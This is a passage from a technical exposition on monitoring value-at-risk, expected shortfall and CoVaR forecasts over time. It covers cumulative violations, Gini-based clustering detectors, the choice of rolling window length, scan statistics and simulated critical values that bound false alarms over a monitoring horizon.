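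Suppose two banks both have a VaR of $2 million and an ES of $3 million. When the first bank's loss exceeds VaR, it is always close to $3 million. When the second bank's loss exceeds VaR, it is about $2.1 million nine times out of ten and about $11.1 million the tenth time. Both forecasters are ideal, but the first one's errors (loss minus ES) are tiny, while the second one's are about −$0.9 million or +$8.1 million. No single critical value would suit both series, and the shape of the tail may also change from day to day.

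Khalaf, Leccadito and Urga (2022), in *Multilevel and Tail Risk Management*, connect this to a 1956 theorem of Bahadur and Savage. Because ES is a mean, a test with its stated level for every possible distribution has no power unless the tester restricts the distributions. A very rare, very large loss can change the mean a great deal without appearing in the sample.

The way round the unknown distribution starts from the fact that ES is an average of VaRs. Let VaR(u) be the loss exceeded with probability u. Then

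ES = (1/p) ∫₀ᵖ VaR(u) du.

Instead of averaging the VaRs, one can average the violations. Du and Escanciano (2017), in *Backtesting Expected Shortfall: Accounting for Tail Risk*, base their tests on this cumulative violation, which for day t is

H_t = (1/p) ∫₀ᵖ I_t(u) du,

where I_t(u) equals 1 if the loss exceeds VaR(u). The loss exceeds VaR(u) exactly when its PIT, U_t, is above 1 − u. The integral therefore has a simple form: H_t is 0 if U_t is at most 1 − p, and (U_t − 1 + p)/p otherwise. With p = 5%, a PIT of 0.95 or less gives 0, a PIT of 0.96 gives 0.2 and a PIT of 0.99 gives 0.8.

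If the forecast is ideal, H_t is zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1. It is independent from day to day because the PITs are. Hoga and Demetrescu give its mean, p/2, and its variance, p(1/3 − p/4), neither of which depends on what the bank trades. For p = 5%, they are 0.025 and 0.016.

A monitor of cumulative violations tests whether the forecast is right at every level beyond VaR. This null hypothesis is stronger than the hypothesis that ES is correct, so the monitor may reject a correct ES. Suppose the second bank's forecaster mistakenly issues the first bank's tail, which has the right VaR and ES. In nine violations out of ten, the loss of $2.1 million is smaller than any loss in the forecast tail, so H_t is 0, and in the tenth it is 1. The average on violation days is therefore 0.1 instead of 0.5. With enough data, the monitor would raise an alarm because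 the tail is wrong, even though ES is right.

The opposite error is more dangerous. H_t can never exceed 1, however large the loss. Suppose the forecast ES is $3 million, but the forecast leaves out a one-in-10,000 daily chance of a $1 billion loss. The ES should then be about $5 million. There is a 90% chance that no such loss occurs in 1,000 days, and if one does, it counts for no more than a loss at the far end of the forecast tail. H_t has a known distribution partly because it is bounded, but the bound also prevents the monitor from detecting this kind of fault.

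Cumulative violations also combine the frequency and severity of violations, so errors in the two can offset each other. A forecaster whose VaR fails on 10% of days instead of 5%, but whose H_t averages only 0.25 on those days, still has the expected overall mean of 0.025. Hué, Hurlin and Lu (2024), in *Backtesting Expected Shortfall*, criticise PIT-based tests of ES because they don't test frequency and severity separately. Their alternative uses two series, the times between violations and the severity of each violation.

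### What the forecaster has to report

To check VaR, a supervisor needs only the stated figure and the loss. Cumulative violations require the PIT on every violation day, and calculating it takes the forecast distribution beyond VaR. Banks regard these distributions as confidential. Dimitriadis and Hoga consider tail PITs a reasonable compromise because they are enough for many tests, they don't reveal the distribution, and US banks already have to report them.

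A probability integral transform (PIT) can be calculated only after the loss has occurred, and a supervisor who receives only PITs can't tell whether they are genuine. A bank could send uniform random numbers and pass the tests. Dimitriadis and Hoga suggest that the bank deposit its tail forecast with a trustee before the outcome. The trustee would calculate the PIT and pass only that number to the supervisor.

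Khalaf and colleagues use VaR at several levels instead of the forecast distribution. For example, if the forecaster states VaR figures for violation probabilities of 5%, 3.75%, 2.5% and 1.25%, N_t is the number of these figures that the loss exceeds on day t. If all four are ideal, N_t is 0 with probability 95% and takes each of the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 with probability 1.25%, independently from day to day. They prove that N_t, divided by the number of levels, converges in distribution to H_t as the number of levels grows. Their method needs only the violations, so they could test risk figures that Bloomberg publishes for exchange-traded funds without seeing the models behind them. They found that the figures did not reflect tail risk adequately.

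For a set of quantile forecasts, Arnold and colleagues calculate a lower and an upper bound for the unknown PIT, which differ by 0.1 if the forecaster states every tenth percentile. Their definition of calibration restricts the distributions of the two bounds but does not fully specify them, and the bounds may be dependent over time. This is enough for their sequential tests but not for simulating exact critical values.

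### CoVaR and the need to monitor two series

Supervisors also want to know how a bank fares when the whole market is in trouble. CoVaR measures this as the bank's VaR given that the market's loss has exceeded the market's own VaR. This is the definition Dimitriadis and Hoga use. The original definition by Adrian and Brunnermeier instead requires the market's loss to equal its VaR exactly, which usually has probability zero, so there would be no occurrences to count.

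Let p be the probability that the market's loss exceeds its VaR, and r the probability that the bank's loss then exceeds its CoVaR. Two indicators describe each day. I_t is 1 if the market's loss exceeds its VaR, and J_t is 1 if, in addition, the bank's loss exceeds its CoVaR. Given the past, the market's VaR fails with probability p. By the definition of CoVaR, the bank's loss exceeds it with probability r given the past and a market violation. Multiplying the two gives the joint distribution:

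- I_t = 1 and J_t = 1 with probability pr;
- I_t = 1 and J_t = 0 with probability p(1 − r);
- I_t = 0 and J_t = 0 with probability 1 − p.

J_t can't be 1 when I_t is 0. The pairs are independent from day to day, by the same conditioning argument as for violations of a single VaR. Dimitriadis and Hoga prove this and give a simple way to simulate the pairs. Each day uses two new independent uniform numbers. I_t is 1 if the first is below p, and J_t is 1 if, in addition, the second is below r.

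The joint distribution of the indicators doesn't depend on how closely the bank's losses follow the market's. A bank that always loses money when the market does has a higher CoVaR than an otherwise similar bank with no such link, but each bank's loss exceeds its ideal forecast with the same probability r.

J_t alone is not enough to monitor CoVaR, because its probability is the product pr, and other pairs of levels have the same product. Suppose the losses of a market and a bank are independent and standard normal, and both levels are 5%. The correct forecasts are then 1.64 for both the market's VaR and the bank's CoVaR. If a forecaster states 1.28 and 1.96, these correspond to levels of 10% and 2.5%, which have the same product, 0.25%.

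| Forecaster | Market VaR | Bank CoVaR | Expected market violations in 1,000 days | Expected joint exceedances in 1,000 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ideal | 1.64 | 1.64 | 50 | 2.5 |
| Wrong levels | 1.28 | 1.96 | 100 | 2.5 |

Both forecasters have joint exceedances with probability 0.25% a day, independently over time. Their series of J_t therefore have the same distribution, and a monitor that uses only J_t cannot tell them apart with any amount of data. I_t easily distinguishes them, because the second forecaster has twice the promised number of market violations. For this reason, Dimitriadis and Hoga monitor both I_t and J_t. They rely on Fissler and Hoga's theorem that both indicators have the right probabilities given the past only if the VaR and the CoVaR are both correct.

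When a supervisor monitors several banks, all of them share one market series, and each has its own series of joint exceedances. The joint distribution above holds for each bank separately, but ideal forecasts do not determine how often two banks exceed their CoVaRs on the same day.

The same method works with the roles reversed, for the market's VaR given that a particular bank is in distress. Each bank then also needs its own VaR series, because the distress event differs from bank to bank.

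Dimitriadis and Hoga monitor average losses in a crisis by combining CoVaR with cumulative violations. Conditional expected shortfall (CoES) is the bank's average loss on days when the market's loss exceeds its VaR and the bank's loss exceeds its CoVaR. The CoES series is zero except on those days, when its value is how far into the forecast tail the bank's loss fell, on a uniform scale from 0 to 1. As with ES, this tests the whole conditional tail, so the forecaster has to provide that tail or its PITs. The market's VaR indicator again has to be monitored alongside this series.

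With both levels at 5%, only 2.5 days in 1,000 are expected to give a value above zero. Marginal expected shortfall (MES), the bank's average loss on all days when the market's loss exceeds its VaR, corresponds to r = 1. About 50 days in 1,000 then give a value above zero, but the forecaster has to get the bank's entire distribution right on those days, including small losses and gains.

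## Choosing a detector and a rolling window

The choice of detector affects which faults the monitor catches and how soon. It doesn't affect the bound on false alarms, because the designer can simulate a critical value for any statistic computed from a series with a known distribution.

A record of violations can have two faults. The violation rate can differ from p, or the violations can depend on each other, which in risk forecasting usually means that they cluster. Krämer and Wied (2015), in *A simple and focused backtest of value at risk*, consider clusters the more dangerous fault in practice, because a cluster means that the forecaster didn't raise the VaR enough after the first large loss. The detector of Dimitriadis and Hoga has one part for each fault, and both parts use only the latest m days.

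### The violation rate

Let S_T be the number of violations in the window that ends on day T. The rate part starts from the absolute gap between the observed and the promised rate,

V_T = |S_T/m − p|.

With m = 20 and p = 0.05, an ideal forecaster averages one violation per window. Four violations give V_T = |0.20 − 0.05| = 0.15.

To judge whether 0.15 is a lot, the designer needs to know how V_T varies under ideal forecasts. Dimitriadis and Hoga simulate its mean and variance. In this small case the binomial distribution gives them directly: the mean is 0.036 and the standard deviation 0.033. The rate part of the detector is the standardised value

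R_T = (V_T − mean)/(standard deviation),

which is about 3.5 for four violations in 20 days.

### The gaps between violations

The second part compares the lengths of the gaps between violations. The first gap, d₁, runs from the start of the window to the first violation, d₂ from the first violation to the second, and so on. Krämer and Wied proposed measuring how unequal these gaps are with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes. It is 0 if all gaps are equal and gets closer to 1 as a single gap takes up more of the total. Writing d̄ for the mean gap, the formula is

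g_T = (1/S_T²) Σᵢ Σⱼ |dᵢ − dⱼ| / (2d̄),

which is the average difference between two gaps divided by twice the mean gap. Two records with four violations in 20 days show how it works:

| Violations on days | Gaps | Mean gap | Average difference | Gini coefficient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2, 3, 4 and 18 | 2, 1, 1, 14 | 4.5 | 5 | 0.56 |
| 5, 10, 15 and 20 | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The rate part is the same for both records, so they differ only in the Gini coefficient. If four violations fall on random days of a 20-day window, their Gini coefficient averages 0.32. The first record's coefficient is well above this average, and the second's is the lowest possible.

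Doubling every gap leaves the Gini coefficient unchanged. Krämer and Wied conclude that, in large samples, it reacts to clustering but not to a wrong violation rate. For independent violations, the Gini coefficient of the gap distribution is (1 − p)/(2 − p), or 0.487 for p = 5%. Malecka (2022) derives this in *Asymptotic properties of duration-based VaR backtests*. The difference between two gaps equals their sum minus twice the shorter one. A gap lasts 1/p days on average. Two independent gaps both continue past a given day with probability q², where q = 1 − p, so the shorter one lasts 1/(1 − q²) days on average. The average difference is therefore 2/p − 2/(1 − q²). Dividing by twice the mean gap gives q/(1 + q), which equals (1 − p)/(2 − p).

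g_T is lower in short records. In a 20-day window, it averages 0.23 with two random violations and 0.32 with four, and it is always 0 with one. Krämer and Wied therefore simulate a separate critical value for each number of violations. Dimitriadis and Hoga instead standardize g_T with a single simulated mean and a single standard deviation, whatever the number of violations. Their clustering part, C_T, therefore also tends to rise a little when violations are frequent but not clustered.

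The formula also leaves out the days since the last violation. Krämer and Wied exclude them because an unfinished wait doesn't have the same distribution as a completed gap. Suppose the only violations in a 20-day window are on its last three days. The gaps are 18, 1 and 1, and the Gini coefficient is 0.57. After 16 more days without a violation, the same three violations are on days 2, 3 and 4 of the window. The gaps are now 2, 1 and 1, and the coefficient is 0.17. The detector is thus most sensitive to a cluster when it arrives, and soon becomes less sensitive to it as the window moves on.

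Hoga and Demetrescu measure clustering by summing the squares of the gaps, an idea from earlier backtests, and they include the gap from the last violation to the day after the window ends. In the same example, the sum falls only from 327 to 295, while three violations placed at random in 20 days give 164 on average. They divide the sum by the probability of the observed number of violations, so an unusual number of violations also raises the result.

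Krämer and Wied compared their Gini test with four rivals, including one based on squared gaps, in a simulation of returns with changing volatility. They counted the lowest 5% of returns in each simulated record as violations, so the violation rate was always correct and the tests could detect only clustering. When the influence of past returns on volatility halved every 5 days, the Gini test rejected 29% of records of 252 days and 73% of records of 1,000 days. The best rival rejected 22% and 59%. When the influence took 80 days to halve, the Gini test rejected 11% of the 1,000-day records, while the test based on squared gaps rejected 26%. The Gini coefficient is a good choice for detecting short, dense clusters of violations, but a poor one when the violation rate rises and falls slowly.

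### Combining the two parts

The detector is a weighted sum,

D_T = a·R_T + (1 − a)·C_T,

and the monitor raises an alarm when D_T reaches the critical value. The designer chooses a between 0 and 1. Dimitriadis and Hoga use 0.5 by default.

The two parts need standardising because the clustering part would otherwise dominate the rate part in their sum. With m = 250 and p = 5%, V_T averages 0.011 with a standard deviation of 0.008, while Gini coefficients are typically between 0.4 and 0.5. Dimitriadis and Hoga introduced this standardisation to balance the two parts better than Hoga and Demetrescu's procedure did.

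Because D_T is a sum, one part can offset the other. The evenly spaced record above has a rate part of about 3.5, but its Gini coefficient of 0 is below the average for ideal forecasts, so C_T is negative and lowers D_T. A forecaster with far too many evenly spaced violations therefore gets a later alarm than the rate alone would justify. A designer could avoid this by giving each part its own critical value and raising an alarm when either part crosses its value, but would then have to split the allowed error between the two parts.

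### Detectors for expected shortfall

Monitors of expected shortfall (ES) use cumulative violations, which take values between 0 and 1 instead of just 0 or 1, so a count no longer captures everything. For their monitors of average losses in a crisis, Dimitriadis and Hoga replace the rate part with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest vertical distance between two cumulative distribution functions. The first gives the share of the window's values that are at most x, and the second gives the same share under ideal forecasts. For the ES of a single series, a value under ideal forecasts is 0 with probability 1 − p and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1, so the ideal share is 1 − p(1 − x).

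At x = 0, the distance between the two functions is |S_T/m − p|, because the share of zeros is the share of days without a violation. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is therefore at least V_T. Severity raises it above V_T only if the distribution of values beyond VaR is wrong enough to create a larger gap at another x. Suppose a window of 250 days contains about the expected 5% of violations, but every loss beyond VaR lands at the far end of the forecast tail. The observed share then stays near 0.95 until x reaches 1, while the ideal share climbs towards 1, so the statistic is about 0.05, which is the largest value an error in severity alone can produce.

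Olmo and Pouliot cite a proof that the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is insensitive to errors in the tails of a distribution, and describe weights that correct this. This matters less here because the monitored series leaves out everything below VaR, but the statistic can still be insensitive to errors in the most extreme losses.

To check for dependence, Dimitriadis and Hoga adapt a test that Hong published in 1996. It uses the autocorrelations of the window's values, where the autocorrelation at lag j, written ρ_j, is the correlation between values j days apart. The statistic is

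M_T = m Σⱼ κ²(j/h) ρ_j²,

where κ(z) = sin(πz)/(πz) and h, which they set to log m, controls how fast the weights fall. With m = 250, h is 5.5, and the weights are 0.90 at one day, 0.34 at three days and 0.01 at five. Beyond that they stay below 0.05, so the statistic measures dependence over roughly the first four days. Hong found that a small h gives more power but can distort an ordinary test's false alarm rate. For a monitor with simulated critical values, this distortion doesn't matter. The squares mean that negative autocorrelation counts as much as positive, unlike in the Gini part, where only clusters raise the detector.

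Dimitriadis and Hoga standardise both statistics and combine them with weights a and 1 − a, as before. Hoga and Demetrescu had also used squared autocorrelations of cumulative violations, but with a fixed number of lags and equal weights. One of their versions uses all the data since monitoring began instead of a rolling window.

### Rolling windows and sums from the start

Whether to discard old data depends on when the fault is likely to begin. Suppose a forecaster is ideal for 750 days and then its violation rate doubles from 5% to 10%. The table gives the expected number of excess violations divided by the standard deviation of the violation count under ideal forecasts.

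| Data used | 50 days after the fault begins | 100 days after | 250 days after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Latest 50 days | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Latest 100 days | 1.1 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Latest 250 days | 0.7 | 1.5 | 3.6 |
| All days since the start | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.8 |

The sum from the start reacts slowest, because 750 good days dilute the bad ones. It would have been the best choice if the fault had been there from day one. After 1,000 days, its expected excess would be 7.3 standard deviations, against 3.6 for a 250-day window. This advantage matters most for small faults. With a true rate of 7% from the first day, the expected excess never rises above 1.5 standard deviations for the 250-day window, but reaches 2.9 by day 1,000 for the sum from the start.

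Researchers have compared the same options for change-point detection, the search for the moment when a series changes its behaviour. They usually call the sum from the start a CUSUM and the rolling sum a MOSUM. *Sequential change point tests based on U-statistics* confirms that the CUSUM has less power and raises its alarms later when a change comes late. The 2019 paper also cites a comparison in which the MOSUM was very quick to find the changes it detected, but missed noticeably more of them.

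Two compromises keep some of the older data. The modified MOSUM drops a fixed fraction of the record, so its window grows over time. The Page-CUSUM takes the largest deviation over all possible starting days, so it needs no window length. *Asymptotic Distribution of the Delay Time in Page's Sequential Procedure* (2013) shows that the Page-CUSUM's performance depends less on the date and size of the change than the ordinary CUSUM's does.

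Most of these methods look for a change from an initial period that the user trusts. A forecast monitor needs no such period because the forecaster has already stated the rate p, so it can also detect a forecaster who was miscalibrated from the start. Dimitriadis and Hoga count this as an advantage over earlier monitors of correlation and other approximations to systemic risk.

Rolling windows make sense when a forecaster with a good record may suddenly fail, for instance because a crisis makes a model obsolete. They also make some clustering of violations appear as an error in the violation rate. The forecaster from the previous section whose figure never changes has violations on 5% of calm days and 29% of turbulent ones, so 20 turbulent days produce about six violations on average instead of one. A 20-day window covering those days would show a rate far above 5%, while a window of several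 years would show a less extreme rate with the violations clustered in time.

### How long the window should be

A longer window contains more violations, so chance has less influence on the observed rate, but it takes longer to fill with data from after the fault. In the table, the 50-day window has the largest expected excess at first, but that excess is never more than 1.6 standard deviations. The window therefore depends on extra violations occurring by chance to raise an alarm, though every 50 days bring entirely new data and another opportunity for this. The critical value for a short window also has to allow for the larger number of separate windows within the horizon.

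*A communication-efficient, online changepoint detection method for monitoring distributed sensor networks* (2024) found the same trade-off in simulations of sensor data, with larger windows detecting small changes more often but large changes slightly later. *The Multiple Change-in-Gaussian-Mean Problem* (2024) applied windows of 100, 50 and 25 observations to one series with several changes. The longest window missed two later changes, and one of the shorter windows missed the first. A designer who doesn't know which kind of fault to expect can run several window lengths at once, or all of them, as *Fast Online Changepoint Detection via Functional Pruning CUSUM statistics* (2021) does with an efficient algorithm. Each additional window makes a false alarm more likely, so the critical value has to rise.

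Hoga and Demetrescu compared rolling windows of m = 25, 50 and 100 days for forecasts of value-at-risk (VaR) and expected shortfall (ES). In their simulations, the fault began on different days up to day 250, and they recorded how often and how quickly the monitor raised an alarm. They also ran an ordinary backtest on the forecasts with and without monitoring to see whether monitoring improved them. For VaR, windows of 25 and 50 days did about equally well, and 100 days did worse. For ES, the differences were smaller. Hoga and Demetrescu slightly preferred 50 days for its power and the improvement in the forecasts.

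This result is evidence for short windows when the monitoring period is also short. A monitor that needs a full window can't raise an alarm before day m, and 100 days is much of a trading year. Dimitriadis and Hoga use 250-day windows with a horizon of n = 1,000 days, so a fault on day one can't cause an alarm for about a year. They note that monitoring could start earlier with a window that grows to its full length, but they avoid this because it would make the mathematics much more complicated. A bank with a record of earlier forecasts could instead use it to fill the first window. The critical value would then have to account for the additional data, and the bank would have to choose the starting date without looking at how the forecasts had performed.

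One reason to accept the long wait is that some events are rare. Monitoring CoVaR requires counting the days when the market's and the bank's losses both exceed their forecasts. If both levels are 5% and the forecasts are ideal, this happens on 0.25% of days, so a 250-day window contains 0.625 such events on average. Such a window contains no events 53% of the time and at most one 87% of the time, so the clustering part is useless most of the time. The probability of three or more events is 2.5%, and it rises only to 13% if the true rate is twice the forecast rate.

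Lengthening the window hardly solves the problem, since a window with five expected events would have to cover 2,000 trading days, or about eight years. A 50-day window would have only 0.125 expected events. Monitoring less extreme levels helps more. If both levels are 10%, a 250-day window has 2.5 expected events, four times as many as at 5%, but the monitor then checks forecasts of milder distress. Dimitriadis and Hoga tested both choices in their simulations and used the 5% levels for the US banks.

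### One-sided and two-sided alarms

The rate part of Dimitriadis and Hoga's detector is two-sided because V_T is an absolute value. In a 250-day window with p = 5%, 6 violations give the same value as 19, since both differ from the expected 12.5 by 6.5. The clustering part is one-sided because Dimitriadis and Hoga, like Krämer and Wied, see no danger for risk management in perfectly regular violations, although these are also evidence against independence.

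A regulator who cares only about banks that understate their risk would detect them slightly sooner with a one-sided detector, which raises an alarm only for too many violations. On any single date, an ideal forecaster has 19 or more violations with probability 4.7% and 6 or fewer with probability 3.1%, so a two-sided test that rejects at these values has a false alarm probability of 7.9%. A one-sided test with the same false alarm probability could reject at 18 violations instead of 19.

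Dimitriadis and Hoga nevertheless keep the two-sided version because CoVaR depends on the market's VaR. If the stated market VaR is too high, the days that count as a crisis are rarer and worse than they should be. If a bank's losses tend to rise with the market's, its losses would then exceed even a correct CoVaR figure too often on those days. Overstating the market's VaR looks cautious but can thus distort the evaluation of the banks, and Dimitriadis and Hoga consider this interaction too unclear to ignore.

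For rare violations, the choice makes little difference. An ideal forecaster of a 1% VaR has an 8% chance of no violations in 250 days, so even a year without any is weak evidence that the forecasts are too cautious. The same is true of a 5% VaR over 50 days. Detecting overcautious forecasts requires a longer window, a larger p, or both.

### Tailoring the detector to a feared fault

The bound on false alarms holds for any function of the monitored series, so Dimitriadis and Hoga suggest that users design detectors for the fault they worry about. The simplest way is to change the weight a. A bank that is confident about its average violation rate but suspects its model adapts too slowly in a crisis can set a below 0.5 to give more weight to clustering.

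A supervisor who worries about the size of losses beyond VaR might test their frequency and severity separately, as Hué and colleagues do, so that errors in the two can't cancel out.

Under ideal forecasts, a market violation today does not help predict whether a bank will exceed its CoVaR tomorrow. Dimitriadis and Hoga left this property out of their detectors, although testing it could catch models that miss how distress spreads from the market to banks with a delay. Such a test would combine the market's series with the bank's, so an alarm would no longer show which institution's forecasts had failed. They considered that information more important than the additional power.

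The user has to choose the statistic, the weight and the window length before observing the first outcome. Someone who tries several detectors on the same record and keeps the one that raises an alarm has in effect monitored with all of them, so the critical value for a single detector no longer bounds the probability of a false alarm.

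## Computing critical values for the whole monitoring period

Once the designer has chosen a detector D_T and a window length m, one number is still missing: the critical value c at which the monitor raises an alarm. A sound forecaster receives a false alarm if D_T reaches c on any date from m to the end of the horizon n. This happens exactly when the largest of these detector values reaches c, so

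P(D_T ≥ c for at least one T from m to n) = P(max D_T ≥ c).

The designer therefore needs the distribution of the maximum under ideal forecasts, and chooses c so that the maximum reaches c with probability at most α. A critical value for a single date would be too low.

### Two violations in a row

Suppose a monitor raises an alarm as soon as violations occur on two consecutive days, and p is 5%. On any given pair of consecutive days, a sound forecaster triggers the alarm with probability 0.05², or 0.25%.

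Let a(n) be the probability of no alarm in n days. If the last day brings no violation, which has probability 0.95, there is no alarm as long as the first n − 1 days had none. If the last day does bring a violation, the day before must not have brought one. This combination has probability 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, and the first n − 2 days must also be free of alarms. Hence

a(n) = 0.95·a(n − 1) + 0.0475·a(n − 2), with a(0) = a(1) = 1.

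For a rule that requires three violations in a row, the same argument adds a third term, 0.002375 times the probability of no alarm in n − 3 days. The table gives the probability of at least one false alarm.

| Horizon | Alarm after two in a row | Alarm after three in a row |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 days | 0.25% | 0% |
| 20 days | 4.4% | 0.2% |
| 250 days | 45% | 2.9% |
| 1,000 days | 91% | 11% |

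The chance of a false alarm grows with the length of the monitoring period. If a bank accepts a 5% chance of at least one false alarm over the whole period, it can use the two-in-a-row rule for at most 22 days and the three-in-a-row rule for at most 433. A critical value from a study with a one-year horizon is therefore unsuitable for a bank that plans to monitor for four years.

The attainable error probabilities are also discrete. Over 250 days, a sound forecaster will almost certainly trigger an alarm if one violation is enough. The probability of a false alarm falls to 45% if the rule requires two violations in a row, 2.9% if it requires three, and 0.15% if it requires four. None of these is close to 5%, so the bank has to use the three-in-a-row rule and lose some power. In theory, it could choose a rule at random on the first day, with a 5% chance of using two in a row and a 95% chance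 of using three, which would bring the overall error probability to 5%. But a forecaster who received an alarm because of this lottery would have good reason to complain.

### The largest count in a rolling window

The two-in-a-row rule is a rolling count with a two-day window. The scan statistic is the largest count in any window of a given length. Statisticians use it to judge whether a cluster of events is too dense to be due to chance. Its distribution gives the critical value for a monitor that only counts violations.

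Naus published exact formulas for independent yes-or-no events in 1974, according to *Scan statistic tail probability assessment based on process covariance and window size* (2013). *Approximation for the distribution of extremes of one dependent stationary sequences* (Amărioarei, 2012) uses Naus's formulas for horizons of two and three window lengths to approximate the distribution over longer ones. The table applies them to the bank's 5% figure, with a window of 250 days and an alarm only for too many violations.

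| Horizon | Lowest count that keeps the error within 5% | Accumulated error | Error on a single date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 250 days | 19 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 500 days | 22 | 4.9% | 0.8% |
| 750 days | 23 | 4.8% | 0.4% |
| 1,000 days | 24 | 3.7% | 0.2% |

A bank that kept the backtest's critical value of 19 and checked it daily for 1,000 days would have about a 43% chance of a false alarm with a sound forecaster. A Bonferroni correction over the 751 dates would be too conservative because it ignores the overlap between windows. It allows a false-alarm probability of only 0.0067% per date and so requires 28 violations. If the true violation rate doubled to 10%, a window containing only data from after the change would reach 24 violations about 60% of the time, but 28 only about 30% of the time.

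Extrapolating from three windows to four works because distant parts of the record share no data. For a critical value of 24, a sound forecaster gets through 500 days without an alarm with probability 98.57% and through 750 days with probability 97.41%, so the extra 250 days multiply the probability by about 0.988. Another 250 days multiply it by nearly the same factor, which gives 96.3% for 1,000 days. Amărioarei refines this extrapolation and shows that its error here is at most about 0.2 percentage points. The bound can be much larger than the actual error. In one of Amărioarei's examples, with p = 5%, a nine-day window and a 90-day horizon, the exact probability of three or more violations in some window is 17.4% and the approximation gives 17.3%, although the bound allows an error of 1.7 points.

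Another approximation treats alarms as rare, separate episodes. In the two-in-a-row example, a new episode begins when two violations follow a day without one. This has probability 0.95 × 0.0025 on each day, so the expected number of episodes over 250 days is 0.59. If the number of episodes follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events, the probability of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.59), or about 45%, in line with the exact figure. *Poisson approximation for two scan statistics with rates of convergence* (2014) gives approximations of this type for general rolling sums and finds them very close to the true probabilities for both yes-or-no and normally distributed data.

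The method behind the recursion for a(n) also allows exact calculation for any horizon. It tracks a state, which records everything about the recent past that affects the next alarm, and updates the probability of each possible state day by day. Statisticians call this Markov chain embedding, and Amărioarei used it to check the approximation. For an alarm after two violations in a row, the state only records whether there was a violation yesterday. For four violations in 20 days, it records the positions of up to three violations in the last 19 days, which allows 1,160 patterns. For 24 violations in 250 days, there are more than 10³² patterns, far too many to list.

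*Distribution-Free Control Charts Based on Runs and Patterns* (2018) uses the same technique to find the distribution of the scan statistic given the total number of events in the record. This conditional distribution doesn't depend on p, so it separates clustering from the violation rate. The conditional distribution is less useful for monitoring because nobody knows the total until the end of the horizon.

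None of these formulas covers a detector that combines a count with the Gini coefficient of the gaps, like the one Dimitriadis and Hoga use. The designer can compute critical values for such a detector by simulation.

### Simulating the maximum

Simulation had already improved ordinary backtests. Małecka (2021), *Testing for a serial correlation*, discusses a VaR backtest based on the gaps between violations. The paper reports that the test's large-sample distribution does not give the stated error rate, and that researchers proposed simulating the distribution under the null hypothesis instead. *Exact inference in diagnosing Value-at-Risk estimates* applies the same method to two other backtests. To adapt it for monitoring, one only needs to simulate the maximum of the test statistic over the horizon instead of its value on a single date.

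For a single series of violations, the procedure is as follows.

1. Fix p, m, n, α and the detector, including the weight a between its two parts.
2. Simulate a large number B of histories with ideal forecasts. Each consists of n random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and a day brings a violation if its number is below p.
3. Use simulated windows to estimate the means and standard deviations that standardise the two parts of the detector.
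4. In each history, calculate the detector on every date from m to n and keep only the largest value.
5. Choose the lowest c that at most a share α of the B maxima reach.

Monitors of cumulative violations follow the same steps, except that the uniform numbers also determine how far into the forecast tail each loss falls. With several forecasters, the fifth step needs an adjustment for the number of series.

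The means and standard deviations in the third step need not be precise. They are part of the definition of the detector, so if the designer uses the same constants for the simulated and the real values, any error affects both alike and leaves the false alarm probability unchanged. The designer can also choose any convention for awkward cases, provided that the simulation follows it too. For example, a window without violations has no gaps, so its Gini coefficient is undefined.

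The fifth step needs care because many histories can share the same maximum. In the two-in-a-row example with 250 days, the longest run of violations is at most two in 97% of histories, so standard software would give two as the 95% quantile. But a monitor that raises an alarm at two has a 45% false alarm rate, so the critical value should be three, the next attainable value. The Basel Committee's amber zone has the same problem on a smaller scale. Dimitriadis and Hoga point out that the false alarm rate cannot always equal α exactly, and choose critical values that bring it as close to α as possible without exceeding it.

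The simulation only has to estimate the upper 5% of the distribution of the maximum. Estimating a Bonferroni threshold by simulation would be much harder, because only about seven in 100,000 simulated values on a given date would exceed it.

### What "exact" means

Hoga and Demetrescu call their procedures exact, while Dimitriadis and Hoga write "(almost) exact". Both terms mean that the critical value comes from the distribution of the detector at the actual m, n and p, rather than from a limit that holds only as the sample grows. The accumulated error can still differ slightly from α, because of the jumps and because B is finite.

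The error from a finite B is easy to calculate. If the detector takes so many values that ties are rare, the accumulated error of a simulated critical value varies around α with a standard deviation of about √(α(1 − α)/B). For α = 5%, this gives:

| Simulated histories | Accumulated error in 95% of simulations |
| --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 3.7% to 6.4% |
| 10,000 | 4.6% to 5.4% |
| 100,000 | 4.9% to 5.1% |

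Martin and colleagues used 1,000 histories to calibrate their monitors of smartphone data. For their 10% target, the true error rate of the resulting threshold has a standard deviation of almost one percentage point. They attribute the small departures from the target in their results to this kind of variation. Since the computation runs once, before monitoring starts, there is little reason to use fewer than 100,000 histories.

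Even a small simulation can control the false-alarm probability exactly on average. Suppose the designer simulates 999 histories, records the detector's maximum in each, and raises an alarm if the detector ever exceeds the 50th largest maximum. If the forecasts are ideal, the real history behaves like a 1,000th draw from the same distribution, so its maximum is among the 50 largest of the 1,000 with probability 5% (or less, if there are ties). This 5% is an average over all the simulations the designer might have run. Once the designer fixes a critical value from one simulation, the false-alarm probability for that value may be 4% or 6%.

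With a discrete detector, simulation error can move the critical value by a whole step. In the table of counts, a threshold of 22 over 500 days has a true error of 4.85%. In about a quarter of simulations with 10,000 histories, more than 5% of the maxima would reach 22, and the procedure would return 23. The higher threshold is conservative but reduces power. Rerunning the simulation until it gives a convenient answer amounts to choosing the critical value by hand, so the designer should fix the number of histories, B, in advance and keep the code and random seed so that others can check the result.

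Dimitriadis and Hoga tested their critical values on 5,000 simulated histories of a market and a single bank, in which volatility and correlation changed from day to day. The forecasts were correct, and the allowed probability of a false alarm over the 1,000-day horizon was 10%. The monitor raised a false alarm in 10.00% of histories when both risk levels were 10%, and in 9.62% when both were 5%. If the true false-alarm rate were exactly 10%, 99% of such experiments would give a rate between 8.9% and 11.1%. The critical values were computed from uniform random numbers alone, so the result supports the claim that the designer needs no model of the market.

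### Critical values that change over time

A rolling detector has the same distribution on every date under ideal forecasts, so a constant critical value spreads the error almost evenly over time. With a critical value of 24 violations, about 1.2 percentage points of error accumulate in every 250 days after the first window.

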